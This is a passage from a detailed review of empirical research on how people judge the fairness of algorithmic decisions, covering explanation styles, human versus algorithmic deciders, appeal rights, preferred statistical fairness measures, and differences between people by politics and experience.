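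A 2001 meta-analysis of 45 studies of human decisions found a correlation of 0.48 between procedural and distributive justice. The higher figure of 0.69 does not establish that people link process and outcome more closely when a computer decides, because the methods also differed. The participants answered single questions about invented strangers, one straight after the other, whereas much of the earlier research surveyed people about decisions they had experienced themselves.

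In this experiment, the style of explanation made little difference. It affected ratings of fair process only for loans, where the effect was barely significant (p = 0.046). With five statements tested in four settings, chance alone would produce about one result at that level. The effect on ratings of appropriate factors was clearer (p = 0.001).

In the smaller experiment, 65 people each saw all four styles. They read about a person whom four lenders or four insurers had turned down, each with a different style of explanation. Here, style affected ratings of fair process and appropriate factors for both loans and insurance, and ratings of deserved outcome for loans. Case-based explanations scored worst, consistently below sensitivity explanations and occasionally below the other two styles. Both experiments had 65 people per style, so a larger sample does not explain why their results differed.

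Binns and colleagues suggested that people who keep seeing one explanation style get used to it and focus on the case instead. The style stands out more when people see four letters about the same applicant, each in a different style. People also saw the same information about the person whatever the style, so those with firm views about which features are fair to use had little reason to change their ratings.

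A fairness score therefore depends partly on what else the respondent has seen. Suppose a bank wants to choose a style for its refusal letters. It may conclude that the style hardly matters if it shows each customer one letter, but that case-based letters are unfair if it shows each customer four. The single-letter result is the better guide to customers who apply to one bank, and the four-letter result to customers who apply to several. It would be a mistake to compare an average from one design with an average from the other. A regulator that banned case-based letters because of the four-letter result would be acting on a dislike that many applicants might never have felt.

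The materials may also have hidden some effects. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) pointed out that the earlier explanations did not come from a real model or describe the same data points, which made the styles hard to compare. They trained a model on the Broward County data behind the COMPAS dispute and used it to generate all four styles automatically. In September 2018, 160 US crowdworkers each rated the fairness of six predictions, all explained in the same style. They rated predictions as less fair with case-based explanations than with input influence or demographic ones, but the differences fell just short of significance (p = 0.06 and p = 0.08). These case-based explanations usually gave the share of identical past defendants with the predicted outcome, not the story of one person like Claire, so the style's weakness may not come only from arguing from a single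 example.

### Human and algorithmic deciders

Some interviewees objected to a computer deciding at all, whatever the explanation. *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (Lee, 2018) tested this by changing only whether a manager or an algorithm made the decision. In September 2016, 228 US crowdworkers each read about one decision and rated how fair it was to the worker concerned, from 1 to 7. Of the four tasks, two require what Lee called mechanical skills, such as processing numbers, and two require human skills, such as intuition and subjective judgement. A small pilot survey had confirmed that people expect algorithms to be slightly better at the mechanical tasks and managers to be better at the human ones.

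| Task | Skills | Manager decides | Algorithm decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning maintenance work in a factory | Mechanical | 6.21 | 5.90 |
| Calling in café staff at short notice | Mechanical | 3.96 | 3.61 |
| Selecting job applicants for interview | Human | 5.78 | 4.20 |
| Evaluating call-centre staff from recorded calls | Human | 6.11 | 3.39 |

The differences were significant only for the two human tasks. Lee had predicted the reverse for these tasks, reasoning that subjective judgement leaves more room for a manager's bias. A few participants mentioned favouritism, but most thought an algorithm would look for keywords in a CV, miss qualities that are hard to measure, or misread a tone of voice.

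Participants gave the two maintenance decisions similar fairness scores for different reasons. They considered the manager's decision fair because assigning work is a manager's job, and the algorithm's fair because it follows the same rules for everyone. The manager's score would presumably fall if the manager turned out to have no authority, and the algorithm's if it turned out to be biased. The café example shows that the decision itself can matter more than who makes it. People objected to the short notice, and rated the manager's decision there as slightly less fair than the algorithm's choice of job applicants.

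With only two tasks of each kind, it is hard to tell what causes the difference. The human tasks are also the only ones that involve judging a worker, so people may object to being judged by a machine even when they think it is competent. Other objections were based on beliefs about what software could do in 2016, which people may have revised since.

Pooled results suggest a smaller gap. Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Analysis and Review About the (Un)Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, combined 21 studies with 7,818 participants and found that people considered algorithmic decisions less fair than human ones. *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to 53 studies with 24,578 participants. The effect sizes below are from the version in Moritz's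 doctoral dissertation, *Four essays on reactions to algorithmic decision-making and their boundary conditions* (2025). They are correlations between whether a human or an algorithm decided and how people rated the decision, and a negative number means the algorithm was rated lower.

| Rating | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Fairness | −0.13 |
| Procedural justice | −0.14 |
| Interactional justice | −0.21 |
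| Trust | −0.20 |

A correlation r between two equally large groups corresponds to a difference of d standard deviations:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

For fairness, d is about −0.26, meaning that people rated algorithmic decisions about a quarter of a standard deviation lower than human ones. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating of a human decision would be higher than a random rating of an algorithmic one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Converting Lee's test statistics to the same scale gives correlations of about −0.52 for selecting applicants and −0.77 for evaluating staff. These two results are among the most quoted in the field but are far from typical.

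The effects vary a lot around the average. For fairness, Moritz estimated that the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.16 within studies and 0.17 between them, which combine to about 0.23. If the effects follow a bell curve around −0.13, nearly three in ten are positive, meaning that people rated the algorithm as fairer. Whether the decision goes for or against a person may explain some of this variation. *For me or against me?* uses five studies to examine whether the outcome can explain why media coverage suggests that people think AI decisions are unfair while surveys suggest the opposite.

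People's reactions also depend on how much the algorithm decides. Across fairness, trust and related reactions, the correlation was −0.16 when the algorithm replaced the human decision-maker and −0.04, not significantly different from zero, when it only assisted one. It made no significant difference whether researchers called the decider "AI", an "algorithm" or "automation", or whether the task was interviewing, CV screening or career development. All three tasks resemble Lee's human tasks, so the lack of a significant difference between them is not evidence against the distinction between human and mechanical tasks.

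The meta-analysis covers only decisions about employees and job applicants, so its average gap for hiring may be a poor guide to bail decisions. Starke and colleagues reviewed 39 studies of perceived fairness, of which eleven were about criminal justice and seven about work.

### Explanation, oversight and appeal

If people object to an unexplained decision by a machine alone, an organisation could explain the decision, have a human check it, or let people appeal. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) tested all three together in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. In their scenario, a bank turns down Kim's loan application. They first asked 58 people to compare several kinds of explanation, and 43% preferred one that combined input influence and sensitivity. They used that kind in the main experiment, where 267 people each read one of 24 versions of the story.

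The versions differed in four ways. Kim either received the explanation or did not. The algorithm either decided alone or passed cases to a bank employee when its confidence was low. Kim had no right of appeal, could object and send the same system new information, or could ask a different human to make a new decision. The loan was for either a house or a holiday. Participants rated informational fairness with four questions, procedural fairness with seven and overall fairness with one.

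The explanation raised ratings of informational fairness, and the right to appeal raised ratings of procedural fairness. The two kinds of appeal did not differ significantly. Human oversight had no detectable effect, and the data were about seven times as likely if oversight has no effect as if it has one. The purpose of the loan did not change the effects of explanation, oversight or appeal.

The two positive results partly follow from what the questions asked. One question about informational fairness asked whether the bank's information was thorough, and an explanation obviously makes it more thorough. One of the seven questions about procedural fairness asked about correcting the decision, and the right to appeal had by far its largest effect on that question. It had a smaller effect on whether people thought Kim had a voice in the process. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rose from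 −1.84 without an appeal to −0.81 with the chance to add information and −0.65 with a new human decision. People still tended to think that Kim had no voice, even with an appeal.

Procedural and informational fairness both predicted overall fairness, but procedural fairness did so much more strongly. Each additional point of procedural fairness was associated with 0.87 more points of overall fairness, compared with 0.27 for informational fairness. A better explanation may therefore improve people's opinion of the letter without much improving their opinion of the decision. This is consistent with the weak correlations with understanding in the earlier British experiment.

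The result for oversight is odd because 75 of the 267 participants asked in their written comments for more human involvement, whether or not their version already included it. But others valued a fast answer (47) or thought that an algorithm avoids human bias (39), so the benefits and drawbacks of human involvement may have cancelled out in the average.

The result also seems to conflict with the meta-analysis, in which people rated algorithms that assist a human almost the same as humans alone. The human's smaller role at Kim's bank may explain the difference. An official who uses a score as advice decides every case, whereas the bank involved an employee only when the algorithm was unsure, and Kim could not know whether anyone had looked at the application. Who the human is may matter too. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*,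 found that the decision-maker's profile affects perceived fairness by changing how able and honest the person seems.

### Perceived fairness and actual disparities

None of these experiments shows whether people give lower ratings to algorithms that really do treat groups differently. To study this question, Dodge and colleagues trained two versions of their model, one on the original Broward County data and one on data they had altered to reduce bias against black defendants. With the altered data, the model's weight for being black fell from 0.177 to −0.036, where zero means no effect, and accuracy stayed at about 67%. The researchers also found 23 defendants, out of roughly 1,000, for whom the original model would have made the opposite prediction if their race alone had been different. Each participant rated two predictions about these defendants and four about others.

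People rated the original model as less fair than the altered one, and the predictions that depended on race as less fair than the others. The gap in ratings between the two kinds of prediction tended to be larger with sensitivity and case-based explanations, which are about the individual defendant, than with the two styles that describe the whole model. In a sensitivity explanation, people could read that the result would have been different for a white defendant.

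This warning seemed to work only for people who already objected to the use of race. The third of participants who considered the use of race fair, or were neutral about it, did not rate the original model as less fair. The effect specific to sensitivity explanations became statistically significant only after the researchers added participants' attitudes to the analysis (p = 0.66 before and p = 0.03 after). The study had only 20 people for each combination of model and explanation style, so that finding needs to be replicated.

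The experiment also made racial bias easier to notice than it usually is. A third of the predictions participants saw depended on race, compared with about 2% in the test data, and race was an explicit input to the model. A model that leaves race out can still disadvantage black defendants through features correlated with race, and a sensitivity explanation would not mention race in that case. Participants reacted to what the explanations showed about race, which is different from detecting unequal results.

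*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024) gives stronger grounds for doubt. Participants predicted people's occupations from short biographies, with the help of an AI recommendation and an explanation of the features behind it. The explanations changed how fair participants thought the AI was, and these perceptions were related to how often they followed its recommendations. But the explanations did not help them tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

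When an explanation highlighted gender rather than information relevant to the task, participants suspected bias. They were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI, but these overrides were no more accurate, according to *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary from Texas McCombs, the University of Texas business school. Schoeffer and colleagues report that when an explanation seemed relevant to the task, participants tended to accept AI errors that matched gender stereotypes. An example would be to label a female surgeon a nurse.

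A developer who aimed for perceived fairness could therefore raise the score by making the explanations look relevant, while the algorithm still made different errors for women and men. Binns and colleagues had already warned that explanations could exploit people's cognitive biases to make a decision seem more just.

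## Which mathematical definition of fairness people's choices match

An algorithm can rarely satisfy every group fairness measure at once, so a developer has to choose between them. Srivastava and colleagues tested which measure people's choices match. They preregistered three hypotheses. For crime prediction, they expected most people to want equal false positive or false negative rates, in line with ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS. For skin cancer prediction, they expected people to want equal accuracy, because medical researchers have experimented mainly on white men and the findings may not hold for everyone else. They also expected people to care more about accuracy, and less about equality, when mistakes are more serious.

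### How a program infers a measure from choices

For each scenario, 100 crowdworkers answered up to 20 questions, each time picking the more discriminatory of two algorithms and explaining why. A program then estimated which of four measures best fitted their choices: demographic parity, equal accuracy, predictive parity or equal false negative rates.

In a simplified version of the question, the ten imaginary people on the screen are five men, three of whom reoffend, and five women, one of whom does. Algorithm 1 labels three men high-risk, two of them reoffenders, and the one woman who reoffends. Algorithm 2 labels the same two male reoffenders high-risk, along with the woman who reoffends and one who does not. Each algorithm makes two mistakes, but Algorithm 1 labels 60% of men and 20% of women high-risk, while Algorithm 2 labels 40% of each. Someone who cares about demographic parity should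 therefore find Algorithm 1 more discriminatory.

To put all four measures on one scale, the researchers used an inequality index. If N is the number of groups, b is the rate for each group and μ is the average of those rates, then:

index = (1 / 2N) × the sum over all groups of [(b / μ)² − 1]

For Algorithm 1's high-risk labels, μ is 0.4, so the rates of 0.6 and 0.2 are 1.5 and 0.5 times the average. Squaring each ratio and subtracting 1 gives 1.25 and −0.75, which add up to 0.5. Dividing by 2N, which is 4, gives an index of 0.125. Algorithm 2's rates are equal, so its index is 0.

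The researchers did not assume that people always pick the algorithm with the higher index. In their response model, the chance that a person who follows a given measure picks Algorithm 1 is:

P(Algorithm 1) = e^(index 1) / [e^(index 1) + e^(index 2)]

With indices of 0.125 and 0, this is 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. A larger gap between the indices makes the choice more predictable.

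Each measure starts with a probability of 25%. After every answer, the program updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule. It multiplies each one by the chance that a person who follows that measure would give that answer, then rescales the four results to add up to 100%. The table shows what happens if the participant picks Algorithm 1, with each index in brackets.

| Measure | Algorithm 1: men, women | Algorithm 2: men, women | Chance of picking Algorithm 1 | Probability afterwards |
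|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity (share labelled high-risk) | 60%, 20% (0.125) | 40%, 40% (0) | 53% | 24.7% |
| Equal accuracy (share of wrong predictions) | 40%, 0% (0.5) | 20%, 20% (0) | 62% | 28.9% |
| Predictive parity (share of high-risk labels that are wrong) | 33%, 0% (0.5) | 0%, 50% (0.5) | 50% | 23.2% |
| Equal false negative rates (share of reoffenders missed) | 33%, 0% (0.5) | 33%, 0% (0.5) | 50% | 23.2% |

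This answer fits both demographic parity and equal accuracy, but it makes only equal accuracy more probable. The inequality index depends on ratios, so error rates of 40% and 0% count as four times as unequal as labelling rates of 60% and 20%, even though both pairs differ by 40 percentage points.

One such answer reveals very little, but some questions are much more informative. If an algorithm gives high-risk labels to only one of four groups, such as black women, its index for demographic parity is 1.5, and a person who follows that measure would pick it over a perfectly equal algorithm 82% of the time. The program therefore always asks the question that it calculates will, on average, most concentrate the probabilities on a few measures.

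The researchers counted a participant as matched if one measure ended with a probability above 80%.

| Measure | Crime prediction | Skin cancer prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 80% | 73% |
| Equal accuracy | 0% | 3% |
| Predictive parity | 2% | 0% |
| Equal false negative rates | 4% | 0% |
| No match | 14% | 24% |

The results did not support either of the first two hypotheses. Careless clicking does not explain the match with demographic parity, because simulated participants who answered at random were not usually matched with it.

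For the third hypothesis, the researchers ran a separate survey. They asked which of three algorithms was morally most desirable.

| Algorithm | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 89% | 99% |
| B | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| C | 86% | 86% | 86% |

As expected, people gave more weight to accuracy when the algorithm predicted skin cancer than when it predicted the severity of flu, and when it determined time in prison rather than the amount of bail. But Algorithm C achieves equality by being worse for both women and men than either alternative, so a person can care a great deal about equality and still reject it. The choice between A and B is more revealing, because B is slightly better for women and much worse for men.

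### Was demographic parity just the easiest to see?

The display may have favoured demographic parity. Harrison, Hanson and colleagues point out in *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning* (2020) that a participant could check it by counting the positive predictions in each group. To check false positive rates, the participant would have to find the people in each group who did not reoffend, count how many of them the algorithm had labelled high-risk, and turn the counts into rates. With up to 20 questions to answer, many participants would probably choose the easier check. A participant matched with demographic parity gave a typical explanation, "It expected only black females to reoffend", which doesn't mention who actually reoffended.

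Srivastava and colleagues checked for this problem by testing 20 people on a second interface, which calculated the measures and displayed them in a menu. Demographic parity matched the choices of 17 people for crime prediction but only nine for skin cancer. The researchers wrote that most participants still followed demographic parity, but nine of 20 is not a majority. The fall from 73% to 45% for skin cancer is also unlikely to be due to chance alone, even in such a small sample. The second test therefore supports the result for crime more strongly than the result for cancer.

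They also repeated the experiment without demographic parity, with 50 people per scenario and two new measures, one of them equal false positive rates. About half of the participants made choices that matched none of the measures, which the researchers took as further support for demographic parity. In the crime scenario, however, 32% matched equal false positive rates. That measure was central to the COMPAS dispute, but the main experiment did not include it, and no version of the experiment tested it directly against demographic parity. People who count false positives will often pick the same algorithm as people who count all positive predictions, so some of the 80% who matched demographic parity may have been counting false positives.

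Finally, the two algorithms always made the same number of mistakes, so participants never had to give up accuracy to get demographic parity. Real developers usually have to give some up when the groups have different base rates. One participant noticed this difficulty and asked, "is it discriminatory to predict correctly?"

### Choosing between realistic algorithms

Harrison and colleagues made people choose between two desirable properties. They told 502 US crowdworkers that a city wanted an algorithm to decide who gets bail, and asked each of them to compare two models. One model treated black and white defendants equally on one property but unequally on the other, and the second model did the reverse. Bar charts showed the rates, so participants didn't have to calculate them.

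| Property | Unequal model | Equal model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79% and 53% | 61% |
| Chance of getting bail | 65% and 41% | 53% |
| Mistaken denial of bail (false positives) | 45% and 24% | 35% |
| Race | Model uses it | Model does not use it |

The researchers took half of these percentages from ProPublica's COMPAS analysis and invented the others. They tested six pairs of properties, each in one version that disadvantaged white defendants and one that disadvantaged black defendants. Each of the 12 comparisons had about 42 participants.

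People preferred equal false positive rates to equal accuracy. When the unequal rates disadvantaged white defendants, 53.7% chose equal false positive rates, 14.6% chose equal accuracy, and the rest were unsure. When they disadvantaged black defendants, 56.8% chose equal false positive rates and 18.2% chose equal accuracy. People did not significantly prefer equal chances of bail (demographic parity) in any comparison. They preferred equal false positive rates to it by 47.4% to 15.8% when white defendants were disadvantaged, and had no significant preference between the two when black defendants were.

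Some people who chose equal false positive rates over equal accuracy may simply have preferred the model that seemed to make fewer mistakes. The model with equal false positive rates was right 79% of the time for one group and 53% for the other, which averages 66% if the groups are the same size. The model with equal accuracy was right 61% of the time for both. The comparison with demographic parity does not have this problem, because the equal rates there are close to the average of the unequal ones.

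In the other nine comparisons, at least 24.4% of participants favoured each side, so a developer who followed the majority would disappoint a large minority. In eight of the 12 comparisons, a significant majority (58.3% to 80.5%) preferred a human judge to either model. Srivastava and colleagues asked only which of two algorithms was worse, so their experiment could not have revealed this preference.

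### Dividing a loan between two applicants

Both experiments compared groups, whereas *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (Saxena, Huang and colleagues, 2019) compared two individuals. Each had applied for a $50,000 loan to start a business, but the loan officer had only $50,000 to lend. The applicants differed only in their loan repayment rates. Participants rated the fairness of three decisions from 1 to 9: giving all the money to the applicant with the higher rate, splitting it equally, or splitting it in proportion to the repayment rates. With rates of 70% and 40%, the proportional split gives the first applicant 70/110 of the money, or about $31,800, and the second about $18,200.

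In March 2018, 200 US crowdworkers each saw one of four pairs of repayment rates.

| Repayment rates | Proportional split compared with equal split | Proportional split compared with giving one applicant everything |
|---|---|---|
| 55% and 50% | Fairer | Fairer |
| 70% and 40% | Fairer | Fairer |
| 90% and 10% | Fairer | No significant difference |
| 100% and 20% | Fairer | No significant difference |

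A second experiment with 1,800 people also specified the applicants' race, with one black and the other white. Participants again rated the proportional split as the fairest overall, although they did not rate it significantly fairer than the equal split when the repayment rates were 55% and 50%. When the rates were far apart, they considered it fairer to give all the money to the applicant with the higher rate than to split it equally, but only if that applicant was black. The researchers interpreted this as some support for affirmative action.

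Saxena and colleagues concluded that people favour "calibrated fairness", which requires that people receive a resource in proportion to their merit. This differs from calibration, which concerns what risk scores mean. The conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because the proportional split also satisfies another definition in the study, which requires only that a worse applicant never receive more than a better one. That split is also the middle of the three decisions, so people who like compromises would choose it without thinking about merit. Most algorithmic decisions, such as whether to release a defendant, have no such middle option.

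The study shows that an equal outcome loses support when people can see a relevant difference between the applicants. Participants in the crime and cancer experiment could also see the true outcomes, but they had to combine them with group membership to tell whether the groups differed.

### Do people understand the measures?

People's choices can match a fairness measure they have never heard of. If a developer cites public support to justify using that measure, it matters whether people would still support it once they understood it. In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) tested how well people in an online US sample understood several measures, presented as rules that a manager must follow.

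The first survey, with 147 people, covered only demographic parity. In the version about hiring, this rule requires the share of female applicants who receive offers to equal the share of male applicants who do. One of the nine test questions asked whether the rule always allows the manager to make offers only to the most qualified applicants. It does not, because the most qualified applicants may not be evenly spread between women and men. On average, people answered 6.2 of the nine questions correctly. Seven of the questions had two possible answers, so guessing would get about four right.

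Fifty-seven people said they had relied at least partly on their own ideas of a correct decision instead of the rule. They scored below 5, compared with 7.1 for those who used only the rule. They also tended to explain the rule less well, so the researchers concluded that they had not understood it, rather than that they had rejected it.

In the second survey, each of 349 people saw one of four hiring rules, illustrated with pictures: demographic parity, equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates, or equalized odds, which requires both error rates to be equal. The average score was 53% of the maximum. After accounting for education, scores for equal false negative rates were 11 percentage points lower than for demographic parity. The false negative rule requires employers to reject the same share of qualified women as of qualified men, and several participants could not see why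 an employer would reject qualified people at all. People with at least a bachelor's degree scored 14 points higher than people who had not finished high school.

In the second survey, the nine questions did not form a consistent measure of understanding, so the researchers dropped different ones for each rule, leaving between four and eight. A difference in scores between two rules may therefore partly reflect which questions remained. People's confidence that they understood the rule was unrelated to their score in that survey, so researchers cannot rely on participants to say whether they understood.

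People who understood the rules better tended to like them less. In the first survey, those who disagreed with demographic parity had an average comprehension score of 7.0, compared with 5.5 for those who agreed with it. Across all the rules in the second survey, comprehension was only weakly correlated with dislike (0.11). Saha and colleagues suggested that people who understand a rule also see what must be given up to follow it. This is a reason to doubt that the 80% whose choices matched demographic parity would all endorse it as a policy. Their choices show what looked discriminatory to them, but they did not have to consider what an employer or a court would give up to prevent it.

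### When the groups really differ

If people object to unequal outcomes mainly when they see no good reason for them, the fairness measure they prefer should change when such a reason appears. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* by studying infra-marginality, the problem that a statistic can differ between groups because the groups themselves differ, even if the algorithm applies the same standard to everyone.

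Suppose a hospital orders a biopsy for every patient whose risk of cancer is above 10%. The same rule applies to patients at the margin, whose risk is exactly 10%, whatever their race. But an error rate covers all patients, including those far from the margin. If most patients in one group have a risk near 0% or 90%, while most in the other have a risk near 10%, the hospital will make many more mistakes about the second group. So the difference in error rates does not show that the hospital holds the groups to different standards.

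The experiment took place between November 2023 and January 2024. Participants read about a cancer prediction system for two groups, Race A and Race B. The researchers thought that differences in how common cancer is would confuse people, so they gave the accuracy of separate models trained on each group instead. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was right 88% of the time and a model trained only on Race B 78% of the time. There were also three times as much data for Race A. Participants rated the fairness of three possible joint systems from 1 to 7:

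- 88% accuracy for both groups.
- 83% accuracy for both groups.
- 88% accuracy for Race A and 78% for Race B.

When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred the systems with equal accuracy. When the separate models differed in accuracy by ten percentage points, the system that kept the difference had the highest average rating in all four versions of the question. It scored significantly higher than the system with equal accuracy at the average level, but its lead over the one with equal accuracy at the higher level was weaker, with p below 0.1 in three of the four versions.

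The amount of data about each race also affected people's choices. When Race A had more data and higher accuracy, people judged no system significantly fairer than another. When Race A had more data but lower accuracy, they more clearly preferred to keep the difference in accuracy. This makes sense if they were considering why the accuracy differed. More data usually makes a model more accurate, so a group with more data and lower accuracy is probably harder to diagnose. A group with less data and lower accuracy may just have received less attention from the people who built the system.

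It is still strange that people would rate 88% and 78% as fairer than 88% for both, since the second system is better for Race B and no worse for Race A. Tong and colleagues suggested that participants used the separate models as a reference point. Participants may also have rated how realistic each system was. They were unusually likely to think about that, because they were recruited through computer science mailing lists, graduate dormitories and LinkedIn groups about data science, and 52 of the 85 rated their knowledge of machine learning above the middle of the scale. Another 295 people started the survey but did not finish it or failed the quality checks. The experiment shows that information about the groups can reverse a preference for equality among people with technical training, but not how common this is among the public.

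### Why the studies disagree

The researchers asked different questions, some about discrimination and some about fairness. An algorithm discriminates if it treats one group worse than another, but it can treat groups equally and still be unfair to everybody. Harrison and colleagues asked about both bias and fairness, and 39% of their participants rated at least one model as at most somewhat biased and at most somewhat fair. One participant explained that a model that mistakenly denied bail to 35% of both groups was unbiased, but that the error rate still seemed high. Asking only about discrimination draws attention to differences between groups and misses this objection. The loan study asked how fair each decision was, which gave participants more room to consider merit.

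The display also determines which measures people can use. Demographic parity requires only the predictions, while error rates also require the true outcomes. People who had to work out error rates from ten small pictures mostly chose as if they had not done so, but many considered the rates important when a bar chart showed them. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024), in *EARN Fairness*, argue that inferring a measure from choices between models hides the measure from participants and may misrepresent their views. They favour explaining each measure directly. But the comprehension scores suggest that the measures are hard to explain, and an explanation can influence people's views as well as reveal them.

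The list of options also affects what people choose. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025) reports a study of a job-matching system in which participants could express preferences for performance measures as well as fairness measures. The researchers sorted participants into clusters, and the two largest, which together contained 89% of participants, were interested only in performance. People who pick demographic parity from a list of four fairness measures might not pick any fairness measure from a list that also includes performance measures.

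Different stakes are the most obvious explanation, since people would be expected to want equal rates of whichever mistake they fear most, but the evidence is mixed. Haider, Clifton and Yin (2024), in *Do Crowdsourced Fairness Preferences Correlate with Risk Perceptions?*, tested this with 213 US participants and three kinds of decision: who needs intensive care, who may use a medical device, and which rent payments are fraudulent. Participants saw that the risks differed. On a scale from 0 to 2, they rated the harm to a patient at 1.89 for wrongly being refused intensive care and 1.06 for wrongly receiving it. They considered wrongly allowing someone to use a medical device worse than wrongly refusing.

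Yet their preferred measures did not differ significantly between the three decisions overall, and the correlations between perceived risk and preferred measure were all non-significant, between −0.15 and 0.08. However, the measures did not fully match people's fears. A person who worries about patients being refused care would probably want to know what share of the patients who need it are refused, but the model in the experiment equalised the share of refusals that were mistaken. Haider and colleagues also did not ask whether people would give up equality for accuracy, the choice that depended on the stakes in the survey about cancer and flu.

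People's choices may not match any single measure of fairness, even for one kind of decision. The 26 participants in *I think this is fair* could assign a separate measure to each feature of a credit decision and set the largest difference they would accept. They tailored their measures to the context and tended to set stricter limits than experts, who often accept a difference of ten percentage points or a ratio of 80% between groups. Some preferred to design their own measure, which researchers cannot detect if they offer only a fixed list.

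## How fairness judgements differ between people

The average judgement can hide differences between groups. If conservatives think it is fair to use a piece of information and liberals do not, a developer who builds the average answer into an algorithm may satisfy neither group. Researchers have compared judgements by politics, demographic group, personal experience and profession, and less often by country.

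### Politics and experience of the courts

*Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Grgić-Hlača, Lima and colleagues, 2022) reports a December 2021 survey of 329 people in the United States about bail decisions, which used the wording of the 2018 bail survey. Respondents rated eight features from the data behind the COMPAS dispute on a scale from 1 to 7: the number of prior offences, the description and degree of the current charge, juvenile felonies, juvenile misdemeanours, age, gender and race. They then answered questions about themselves. Online panels contain few conservatives, so the researchers recruited extra right-leaning people, as well as extra people who had served on a jury, been to prison or been the victim of a crime. Even so, the final sample was 51% liberal and 25% conservative.

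The researchers used a regression model to estimate how the average rating changes with one characteristic when the others stay the same. Politics had a clear effect. Each step on the five-point scale from "very liberal" to "very conservative" added 0.236 points to the average rating, or almost one point across the whole range. Few respondents were very conservative, and their ratings did not clearly fit the trend, so the gap between the two extremes is less certain than the trend.

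One possible reason is that American conservatives tend to explain crime by individual choices and liberals by social conditions. Someone who sees a criminal record as the result of choices has less reason to object when a court uses it. The survey did not measure these beliefs, so this is a conjecture. It also had no question about whether a judge could fairly use the same information without an algorithm, so some of the gap may come from liberals' distrust of algorithms in court.

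The 48 or so respondents who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile felonies 0.82 points lower than otherwise similar people did, and juvenile misdemeanours 0.70 points lower. Across all eight features, their ratings did not differ significantly. Serving on a jury, working in law and having friends or relatives who work in law made no significant difference either. The researchers suggested that an experience may have to be closely tied to the decision, and perhaps unpleasant, to affect people's judgements. The data do not show whether respondents attended a hearing as a defendant, a relative or a victim, and those who attended may have held different views before they went to court.

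### A shared ranking and a disputed line

Although conservatives gave higher ratings than liberals, both put the features in nearly the same order. The researchers measured this with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings of the same items. One takes every possible pair of items and checks whether both rankings put the same one ahead. If they agree on C pairs and disagree on D pairs, and there are n items, then:

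τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1) / 2]

Tau is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Eight features make 28 pairs, so two groups that order only one pair differently have a tau of (27 − 1) / 28, or about 0.93. Tau was close or equal to 1 for any two political groups in the survey.

A developer cannot tell from a shared ranking which features to use. The table gives the model's predicted ratings for two people who differ only in their politics. Both are under 25, neither is white or male, and neither has a bachelor's degree or any of the legal experience the survey covered.

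| Feature | Very liberal | Conservative |
|---|---|---|
| Description of current charge | 5.67 | 6.29 |
| Degree of current charge | 5.67 | 6.28 |
| Number of prior offences | 5.37 | 5.99 |
| Juvenile felonies | 4.15 | 5.21 |
| Juvenile misdemeanours | 3.39 | 4.60 |
| Age | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Gender | 1.43 | 1.74 |
| Race | 1.08 | 1.65 |

Suppose the developer keeps every feature with a rating above 4, the neutral point. The conservative's algorithm would use juvenile misdemeanours and the liberal's would not. With a cut-off of 5, the two people would disagree about juvenile felonies instead, and with a cut-off of 3, about age. The ranking would be enough to choose the features only if something else fixed their number. For example, if a court needed five features to reach some level of accuracy, both people would choose the same five.

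The agreement on the ranking is also limited evidence that people share the same judgements. The features range from the current charge to the defendant's race, and few people would reverse those two. Ranking ten features that were more alike would be a harder test. The rankings are based on group averages, so two liberals could still rank the features quite differently.

### Missing demographic effects

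Age, gender, race and education had no significant effect on the average rating. In separate analyses of each feature, white respondents rated juvenile felonies 0.41 points lower than others did, and men rated the use of race 0.27 points higher. Both results are weak. Leaving politics aside, the analysis estimated 72 effects, and chance alone would make about four of them significant at the usual threshold. Four were significant: these two and the two for bail hearings. The effect of bail hearings on ratings of juvenile felonies is the most credible of the four, because chance would produce an effect that large only about once in 700 tests, but it still needs replication.

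The lack of other effects is weak evidence too, because the survey could easily have missed real differences between some groups. It had a 99% chance of detecting a moderate difference (half a standard deviation) between genders, but only a 65% chance of detecting one that size between people who worked in law and everyone else, because only 25 respondents worked in law. The researchers did not design the survey to detect small effects, which they thought would matter little in practice. The survey also provides little evidence about the views of black Americans, who were at the centre of the COMPAS dispute, because only about 19 respondents were black and the analysis grouped them with all other non-white respondents.

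Other studies mostly agree that demographic effects are few. Albach and Wright found hardly any across six kinds of decision. Grgić-Hlača, Lima and colleagues cite a Dutch survey in which age, gender and education made no significant difference, while knowledge of the field, beliefs about equality and concerns about privacy did. But *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictions* (van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues, 2021) found that gender and past education influenced perceived fairness among 80 crowdworkers, and Pierson found that women were less willing than men to let a course recommendation system use gender.

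If attitudes matter more than demographics, a sample that matches the population by age, sex and race could still contain too many liberals and misrepresent how many people accept the use of juvenile records.

### When the decision is about oneself

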